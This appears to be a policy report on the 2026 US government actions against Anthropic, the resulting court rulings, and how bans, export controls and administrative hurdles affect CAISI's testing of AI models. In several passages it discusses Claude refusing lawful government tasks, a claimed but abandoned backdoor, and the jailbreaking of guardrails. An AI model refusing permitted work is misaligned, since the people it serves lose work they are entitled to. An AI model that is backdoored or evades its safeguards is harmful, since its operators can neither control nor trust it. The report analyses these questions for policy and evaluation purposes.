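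Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude through the model's training, safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers must accept. Claude Gov has a weaker safeguard, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

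In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Michael had little room to compromise after 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

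Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Anthropic said the new wording in the department's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

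The government's argument was mostly about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made the case more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argued that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

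This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, since few armies would want to discover during an operation that their software refuses an order. But it is a better argument for ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with, than for banning Anthropic across the whole government.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order lists only the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare as still in dispute. Michael may have been reading the restriction on autonomous warfare broadly, since software that manages a battle can come close to choosing targets. He and Amodei may never have agreed on what the restrictions covered.

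### The president's order and the Pentagon's designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

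Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". O'Brien and Toropin report that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the technology already built into military platforms. They mention no exception for testing.

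Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal letters, dated 3 March, were narrower. According to Mondaq, they applied only to the department's own procurement and did not cover a contractor's other business with Anthropic. This was the first such designation of an American company.

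The letters relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from procurement for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert such a system. The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which DHS later used against DeepSeek. It covers a much wider range of information technology and refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both laws required the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

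DeepSeek's exclusion in the summer went through an interagency council. Hegseth instead determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action against Anthropic. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Only the president's order applied to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The designation limited what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy and use. Many news reports call both measures "the Anthropic ban", which makes it hard to tell what a civilian tester could do at a given time.

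### The first court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the two statutes have different routes for judicial review. The case in California challenged the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the designation under the 2018 act.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both the section 3252 designation and the president's order. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as reported in WSLS's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon from branding AI firm Anthropic* (2026). She delayed her order for a week so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. At the government's request, the court put the appeal on hold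 until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California forbade the defendant agencies to implement or enforce the president's order "in any manner", or to issue or maintain any instruction to employees or contractors based on it. The defendants included the Commerce Department and its Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From 2 April, the department could not lawfully use the president's order as a reason to tell CAISI's staff to avoid Claude. It could still tell them to avoid Claude for some other reason, since Judge Lin did not require any agency to use Anthropic's products.

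Anthropic did worse in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, although it thought the company would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department gets AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The US was then fighting Iran, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support those operations even after its talks with the company collapsed.

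### Who had access to Mythos in April

On 7 April, between these rulings, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model yet for coding and autonomous work. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials who defend networks wanted to know how good it was, and some wanted to use it.

A week later, Politico reported that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. Reuters could not immediately confirm this, according to CNA's *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, and neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic immediately commented. Staff of at least three congressional committees had also held or requested briefings from the company. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said on the record that the company was discussing Mythos with the administration despite the Pentagon's decision to cut off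 business.

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 includes a score for Mythos Preview, so the centre had almost certainly tested Mythos by then. That doesn't prove it was testing it in April, but it makes Politico's account much easier to believe.

Two other claims from April are harder to check because they rest on unnamed sources. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos, while CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, reportedly had no access to it. If both claims are true, access was almost the reverse of what the court rulings suggest. CISA's parent department, DHS, was also a defendant in California, so Lin's injunction had freed CISA from the president's order. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose designation of Anthropic remained in force.

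The explanation may be that even after a court lifts a ban on a closed model, an agency still needs the developer to give it access. CISA needed an account, and Anthropic decided who got one. For the NSA, April was well within the 180 days the department had to remove Anthropic's products, but a period for removing old software is a weak justification for adopting a model that Anthropic announced a month after the period began. The NSA could perhaps also argue that a free trial is not procurement, which is what the designation restricted.

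Michael offered a different justification in May, telling CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the government was handling as a whole, because of the model's particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. His explanation is a policy reason for an exception, but it includes no legal provision that allows one.

### Testing Mythos and using it for defence

Reports of government "access" to Mythos often lump together two activities with different risks. CAISI tests a model's hacking ability on prepared targets that contain no government secrets, and the government needn't rely on the model afterwards. An agency that deploys Mythos for defence has it search the agency's own code for vulnerabilities. The model then handles details of unpatched flaws in real systems, and the agency may come to depend on it to find new ones.

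The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic applies almost entirely to deployment, where officials feared that Claude would refuse a task or behave unexpectedly at a critical moment. If Claude refuses a task during an evaluation, the evaluator records the refusal and continues. Testers could even assess how serious the Pentagon's concern was by counting how often the model refuses lawful military tasks.

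The distinction is less sharp for a model that finds vulnerabilities. To learn whether Mythos can discover unknown flaws, a tester has to run it on software that people use. If it finds one, somebody has to decide whom to tell. An agency that runs such a test on its own network is also doing some defensive work, whatever it calls the test.

The reports do not make clear which side the NSA's work falls on. An intelligence agency has reasons to test a powerful hacking tool, protect its own systems with it, and use it against others. Each would need a different justification under the designation.

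### On what authority CAISI tested

The government hasn't published the legal basis for CAISI's tests, but there are a few possibilities. In August 2024 Anthropic signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to its major new models before and after release. If the agreement was still in force in 2026, it would explain how CAISI got the model but not why CAISI's staff were allowed to use it, because an agency's agreement with a company can't override the president's instructions to the agency.

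Lin's injunction is the better answer for any test after 2 April, because CAISI needed no exemption from an order that its department was forbidden to enforce. Politico's claim that agencies were sidestepping the president's ban was misleading about CAISI, since the injunction had been in effect for 12 days when the report appeared. But no public statement shows that CAISI relied on the injunction, and its testing may have started earlier. Developers often bring models to CAISI before release, and Anthropic announced Mythos only five days after the injunction took effect. Any work in March would have happened while the president's order still bound the department.

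An unwritten exception could cover that period. The order was a social media post, and officials might have read "all use" to mean ordinary use, or asked someone in the White House whether CAISI could continue. The administration wanted the centre to test advanced models, so permission would not be surprising. But staff would have no written proof that their superiors had approved.

It is also possible that CAISI carried on under its existing agreement while the lawyers argued, without anyone deciding that it should. As with DeepSeek, other agencies can't follow CAISI's example without knowing which explanation is right.

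The White House could have settled the matter for everyone by issuing written rules. The Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a message in April, and draft White House guidance was reportedly circulating, but agency technology chiefs still complained that they lacked clear instructions. Even a favourable draft doesn't authorise anything, and final guidance to civilian agencies would not have removed the Pentagon's designation, which Hegseth had made under powers Congress gave him.

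### The June export controls

In June the administration restricted Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through export controls. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, officials claimed that the models' potential to bypass their security restrictions raised national security concerns. A few weeks later, the administration agreed on guardrails with Anthropic and lifted the controls.

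These export controls restricted whom Anthropic could supply, whereas a staff ban like the February order leaves a company free to sell its product outside the government. The official reasons also differed. In February the Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions were too strict, but in June the administration worried that the restrictions on two models could fail.

The June measure was potentially worse for testing than a staff ban, because it restricted the supplier and an exemption for government staff would not have helped. American export rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A laboratory in California could therefore have had to keep some of its foreign researchers away from a model that their colleagues were testing.

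UK AISI is part of a foreign government and depends on American developers for access to closed models. It is unclear whether the institute lost access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 in June, or whether evaluators who are foreign nationals did. That depends on the order's terms and how cautiously Anthropic applied them. The company could have made exceptions for trusted testers if the government had licensed them, or cut off everyone whose nationality it couldn't verify.

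Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access too, even though an American agency using an American model is not an export. Anthropic may have found it simpler to suspend a service than to sort its users by nationality and location. Whatever the reason, the episode shows that testers who reach a closed model such as Mythos 5 through the developer's servers can lose access in an afternoon. Testers who have downloaded DeepSeek's weights don't face this risk, because neither the company nor an export control can take their copy away.

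The controls also created a practical problem for whoever had to decide when to lift them. Officials can judge new guardrails properly only by attacking them, which requires access to the restricted models and people who know how to jailbreak them. CAISI has such people, but it is unclear whether it tested these guardrails.

### The final ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, exactly six months after the president's order. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond what section 3252 allows.

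Her reasoning relied heavily on the government's concessions. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, he assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after the department installed them. The government later abandoned this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of how the company had dealt with the press.

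Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the president's order. She also set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out the order. She refused to pause her ruling for even seven days. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

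CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes that the government may still choose another supplier as long as it acts lawfully. A civilian agency can therefore reject Claude because it is expensive or because a competitor is better, but not because of the February post.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the words "otherwise manipulate". He held that Anthropic had manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, even though it had done so openly and with good intentions. He accepted that bad intentions would matter under section 3252, which refers to an adversary, so the two courts' readings of the two statutes do not directly conflict.

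The courts disagree about what the Pentagon's continued pursuit of a contract with Anthropic shows. Lin concluded that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage, because they were still telling the company "we are very close here" after announcing the designation. The majority in Washington took the department's willingness to keep negotiating after Amodei had published his criticisms as evidence that it was not punishing him for them, and concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both inferences are plausible, and both could be true. Officials may not have feared sabotage, and they may not have cared much about Amodei's essays until he refused to sign.

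The courts also treated Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the two usage restrictions were contractual and that the company could not enforce them technically. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed to cases in which Claude had failed to do what government users asked. Lin's order describes a similar episode in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about the agency's work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

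An evaluation could help settle much of this disagreement. Testers could give Claude Gov several hundred lawful military tasks, including some close to the two restrictions, and measure how often it refuses. They would have to test Claude Gov itself, because the commercial version's refusals may be little evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. If Anthropic can't change the model once it is installed, as the government conceded, the results would hold until the next update. The department could run the same test on each update before accepting it.

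The majority read the law as not requiring the department to try such a test. Anthropic argued that less intrusive measures were available, but the court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Testing also has limits, because a model that never refused in several hundred trials could still refuse in an unusual situation, and Anthropic could in theory send an update that behaved differently from the last. The same limits apply to every other AI supplier to the Pentagon.

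Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. That description fits any developer of a closed model. National Law Review warns that the government could even designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage and malicious conduct listed beside it, and that Congress had not meant to target an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

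Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about supply chain security. The argument for the majority's reading is that a refusal can endanger soldiers regardless of why the developer trained it in. But that reading puts developers in an awkward position with safety institutes, which test safeguards partly so that companies will strengthen them. A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests more often now has to consider whether the Pentagon might object to a refusal.

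### Where the measures stood in November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also said that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. On 18 November, the government told the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

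The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are not many, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions.

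| Measure | Whom it restricted | Did it bind CAISI? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Yes, until 2 April | Lin permanently barred enforcement on 27 August; the appeal over her March injunction was still open in October |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Military contractors, suppliers and partners | No | Lin set it aside on 27 August |
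| Designation under section 3252 | Pentagon procurement for national security systems | No | Lin set it aside on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Pentagon procurement of information technology generally | No | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic's request for rehearing was undecided on 20 November |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic, as supplier | Not as a user | The government lifted them within weeks |

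CAISI can therefore test Claude without an exemption, as long as Anthropic cooperates and the Commerce Department has no separate objection. The ruling in Washington did not revive the president's order. If the government wins in the Ninth Circuit, CAISI could need an exemption again, and the order as Trump posted it does not name anyone who could grant one.

The Pentagon's own testers are in a harder position. According to Mondaq, contractors can request waivers for individual programmes, so an outside laboratory could ask to evaluate Claude for the department. Without a waiver, the laboratory may not use Anthropic's products on a contract that contains the relevant clause. This also affects tests of other companies' models, since a laboratory testing DeepSeek for the Pentagon could not use Claude as a comparison or to grade the answers.

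It is less clear whether staff inside the department may test Anthropic's models, because the order to remove the company's products covered all of the department's systems. For DeepSeek, section 1532 at least lists evaluation and testing among the grounds for a waiver. A Pentagon employee may therefore have a clearer legal route to testing a Chinese model than to testing an American one that the department had cleared for secret work a year earlier.

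In practice, the department seems to leave some uses of Claude open. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and the department did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses.

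## Administrative obstacles that slow evaluation

Someone with permission to test a banned model may still wait weeks for a network change, a security sign-off or a rented server. Some of these delays come from the ban and would end with it, while others affect every model an agency tests. A government that mistakes the second kind for the first may improve its exemption to the ban without getting results any sooner.

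### Obstacles that come from a ban

A network block can stop everyone on an agency's network, including testers, from reaching the model's API and weights. The chief information officer can open the connection for one machine or account. This is a small technical change, but somebody has to authorise it first.

Unclear authority is harder to deal with. If a ban doesn't name anyone who can approve a test, as with the Commerce email, officials can pass the question to one another, and refusing is safer for them than agreeing. Whoever issued the ban can solve this by naming an approver.

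Doubt about what a ban covers also slows evaluation. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied the federal ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, some officials said they lacked authoritative information on companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. They added that any such information would soon go out of date because companies change their names and buy or sell subsidiaries. A tester who wants to know whether another company's product contains DeepSeek's weights has even less information.

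Contractors also fear breaching their contracts, especially under the DHS order, which would require a laboratory to report its own forbidden use of DeepSeek. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, can write an existing waiver into the contract but can't grant one. CISA can grant waivers under the DHS order, and the Secretary of Defense can grant them under section 1532.

### Waiver requests and the drone precedent

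Waiver requests could become a bottleneck, according to *Defending Against DeepSeek*, a July 2025 policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. The brief appeared shortly after members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. FDD supported restrictions on Chinese AI but expected agencies to have to petition in writing for exceptions, with few experts available to review the petitions. The administration's cuts to technical staff had already left a "severe shortage" of people with AI expertise. FDD therefore asked for more experts, clear timelines and a simpler approval process.

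This argument applies better to the later DHS order than to the bill, which would let agency heads approve their own exceptions. Under the DHS order, CISA has to review each request, and CAISI is trying to hire the same specialists who could do these reviews well.

As evidence, FDD cited the federal ban on Chinese-made drones. Officials at several agencies had reported that waiting for waivers delayed research and operations, but FDD's brief gave no waiting times. The American Security Drone Act's ban on operating such drones began only on 22 December 2025, five months after the brief, so these waits presumably arose under purchasing restrictions or agencies' own policies.

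GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024), an audit of the Department of the Interior, examines one of those policies. In October 2019 the department's leaders told its bureaus by email to stop all nonemergency drone flights. A formal order in January 2020 limited the ban to drones made by certain companies from adversary nations or containing some of their components, but this still covered the department's whole fleet. Nonemergency flights did not resume until October 2022.

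| Drone flights by fiscal year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 3,643 | 1,095 | 972 | 835 | 528 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 1,340 | 192 | 303 | 386 | 689 |
| National Park Service | 588 | 350 | 521 | 715 | 789 |
| Geological Survey | 3,170 | 755 | 964 | 1,594 | 1,649 |

Flights by the four bureaus fell by 73 percent in the first year. GAO cautions that the ban may not explain the whole drop, but it clearly harmed research. Before the ban, about 68 percent of the department's flights supported science. The Geological Survey cancelled a study of a cliff at Harpers Ferry because only drones could photograph the whole face. The Park Service lost long-term data on the world's most endangered sea turtle. The Fish and Wildlife Service turned down a University of New Mexico project to photograph waterfowl and train software to count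 them, because the university's drones broke the rules.

GAO attributes the losses to the ban itself and, after 2022, to a shortage of drones that met the rules. The average price of a drone rose from about $2,600 to over $15,000, and some models took up to six months to be delivered, which is separate from any wait for a waiver. FDD may well be right that waivers were slow too, but it would need other evidence to show that.

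The audit documents a different delay. In May 2021 an internal review concluded that Interior's security precautions were sufficient, partly because the drones mostly flew over land open to the public, but the department did not let ordinary flights resume for another 17 months. A government could be just as slow to change an AI ban after its own testers had found a product safe.

AI testing should recover from a ban faster than drone research did. The Interior Department's bureaus still lacked aircraft after the drone ban ended, and three of the four had lost trained pilots who couldn't make their required flights. A laboratory can download a model's weights as soon as it has permission, and its staff can stay in practice on other models during the ban.

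### Technology chiefs and Mythos

In June 2026, several agencies' chief information officers complained that the White House had given them no guidance on using Anthropic's Mythos, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. They blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. One source said the officers were "arbitrarily blocked" and described a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model, although Anthropic had held its own briefings for them in early May.

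All the sources were anonymous, and the cyber office did not respond to a request for comment. If the prohibition existed, its legal basis is unclear, because an injunction two months earlier had stopped most agencies from enforcing the president's order against Anthropic. Officials may have kept following an order that no longer bound them, or the White House may have had another reason to restrict contact. Written guidance from the cyber office could have resolved the uncertainty.

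A more sympathetic source told Defense One that access to Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet". Agencies would still have to check each flaw the model reported and decide how to respond, and some were more prepared to do so than others. The source said the cyber office had lobbied for wider access to advanced models in some cases, though its approach "may not be uniform".

The technology chiefs wanted Mythos to find flaws in their own networks, and a report of 500 possible flaws is of little use to an agency without the staff to check and fix them. The reply therefore answers them well. It is a poor answer to an evaluator, who learns something from testing the model even if nobody fixes the flaws.

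Before testing a banned closed model, testers still need to talk to the developer about which version the government will receive, whose computers it will run on, and which safeguards will be switched off. A ban on engaging with Anthropic would prevent that conversation, whatever the rules allowed testers to do with the model afterwards.

The complaints are not evidence that the prohibition applied to CAISI, which had its own agreement with Anthropic. In June, the administration put export controls on certain models, which CAISI seems to have tested only days before they went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

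### Obstacles that would remain without a ban

Before a federal agency puts a computer system into use, a senior official normally has to accept its security risks in writing. Cloud services usually need a further review under FedRAMP, a programme that checks them once on behalf of many agencies. CAISI has to consider both requirements for its rented servers, whether they run DeepSeek or an American model. The official who accepts the risk can save time by approving a test environment once, with conditions for adding models, instead of reviewing every model separately.

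The Pentagon is still writing its general rules for assessing the AI models it uses. Congress ordered a standard framework, including FedRAMP requirements, but it isn't due until June 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that developers release new frontier models many times a year. The assessments required by January 2028 cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those used solely for research or testing. An evaluation team may therefore avoid a slow review, but it also has no standard approval to show a hesitant security officer.

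The procurement process slows the purchase of computing time, test questions and outside expertise. The contracting officer controls the purchase, and the agency's leaders can give it priority. In June the president gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could bring in advanced models quickly, but that instruction did not cover CAISI.

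A research agreement can avoid an ordinary purchase but isn't necessarily fast. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, announced in February 2025, produced its first benchmark 20 months later. FedScoop reports that experts selected the chemistry questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, so much of that time may have gone into developing the benchmark.

Computing capacity matters most for agent evaluations. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack, the model had a limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If that limit applied to each of the ten attempts, one model could use a billion tokens on a single test. CAISI's director can choose which tests to run but needs money from NIST, the Commerce Department or Congress to get more computers.

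Hiring is difficult because specialists can earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the government needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and that this would take money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated CAISI's needs using a typical salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. NIST can pay senior researchers more than the usual civil service limit, according to IFP, so its leaders could remove part of this obstacle without a new law.

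Finally, the developer of a closed model decides what the government may test. In May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers take part voluntarily. CAISI's director can negotiate for better access, but only Congress could make providing it a general legal duty. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem, so a banned open-weight Chinese model can be easier to test than a closed American model that every civil servant may use.

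### CAISI's money, staff and legal footing

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, that would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on computing time or other staff.

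UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer includes CAISI's loan, which explains most of the difference between the two funding ratios.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million for all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million, nearly all of CAISI's current funding, and that excludes computing and support staff. IFP wants CAISI to have more money, and it consulted evaluation organisations that may share that interest, but it publishes its assumptions so that others can check them.

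The administration has proposed raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 (NIST, 2026). If Congress refuses, the NIST director could move money from NIST's laboratories, and the Secretary of Commerce could use a departmental fund for one-time expenses.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, so the dispute behind the ban may have contributed to it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Arvind Raman took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman also runs NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

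No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can change or abolish them. The House science committee approved a bill in June that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The bill would make CAISI's position more secure but would not oblige developers to submit their models.

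An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but the order assigns much of the testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd (2026), a letter from Senator Ted Budd to two White House officials. The order may give the government earlier access to American models, but it does little to help test banned Chinese models, whose developers are unlikely to submit them.

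CAISI also has an agreement with GSA. NIST says the agreement will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, GSA's platform for offering AI models to agencies. This could spare agencies from repeating the same tests. It will rarely help with a banned product, because an agency has little reason to assess a product it isn't allowed to buy. The extra work could also take CAISI's staff away from evaluating Chinese models.

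### From a model's release to a published evaluation

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has the clearest dates, which show roughly how long an evaluation takes when the Commerce and DHS bans don't cover the model's developer.

| Date (2026) | Event | What might explain the time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai released the weights | |
| 8 July | CAISI completed its assessment, after 22 days | Testing, and perhaps waits for staff, servers or approval; the public dates don't separate them |
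| 17 July or later | CAISI published the full report, at least 31 days after release | Editing, scientific review or political clearance; the cause of the delay is unknown |

The first two dates come from NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The third is inferred from NIST's full report (2026), which gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

A ban could still have lengthened the first interval, because the DHS order may already have been in force when CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison.

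CAISI's other assessments don't show that bans slow it down. It published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. Despite the Commerce ban, it published its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro within a month of starting tests. UK AISI and CAISI took a week to complete their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. These dates don't account for tests that staff gave up on, or never proposed, because of a ban.

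The DHS order could delay evaluations. If agencies must request an exception 60 days in advance, as one report says, a team that applied on the day GLM-5.2 came out would have needed 82 days instead of 22 to finish evaluating it.

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish where possible, and ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The restriction can't have been complete, because CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. It may apply mainly to American models, or officials may be deciding case by case. ABC News also cites two former officials who say that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. That could speed up approvals or add another person who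 can delay a report.

### Remedies

Each remedy for delay removes a different obstacle.

| Remedy | Who can adopt it | What it speeds up | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing exemption | Congress, or the official who issued the ban | Permission for each new model | Other departments' rules; shortages of staff and computers |
| Isolated test network | The agency's chief information officer and the official who accepts security risks | Network access and security review | The cost of the network; access to closed models |
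| Pre-approved protocol | The official who grants waivers | Review of routine tests | Review of unusual tests |
| Testing by an outside body | The agency, through a contract or research agreement | Work the agency lacks the staff to do | Bans that bind contractors; time spent negotiating |

The rules on foreign drones show how a standing exemption can fail in practice. Congress exempted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce agency, when it needs foreign drones for its science or operations, but Interior still bars NOAA from flying them over Interior's land, according to GAO. CAISI could have the same trouble if it were exempt from a ban but needed to run its tests at another department's laboratory. Interior also has an exemption for buying foreign drones to manage wildfires, but it was reluctant to use it because Congress might later ban the drones. A laboratory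 may likewise hesitate to build a test system that depends on an exemption that could soon end.

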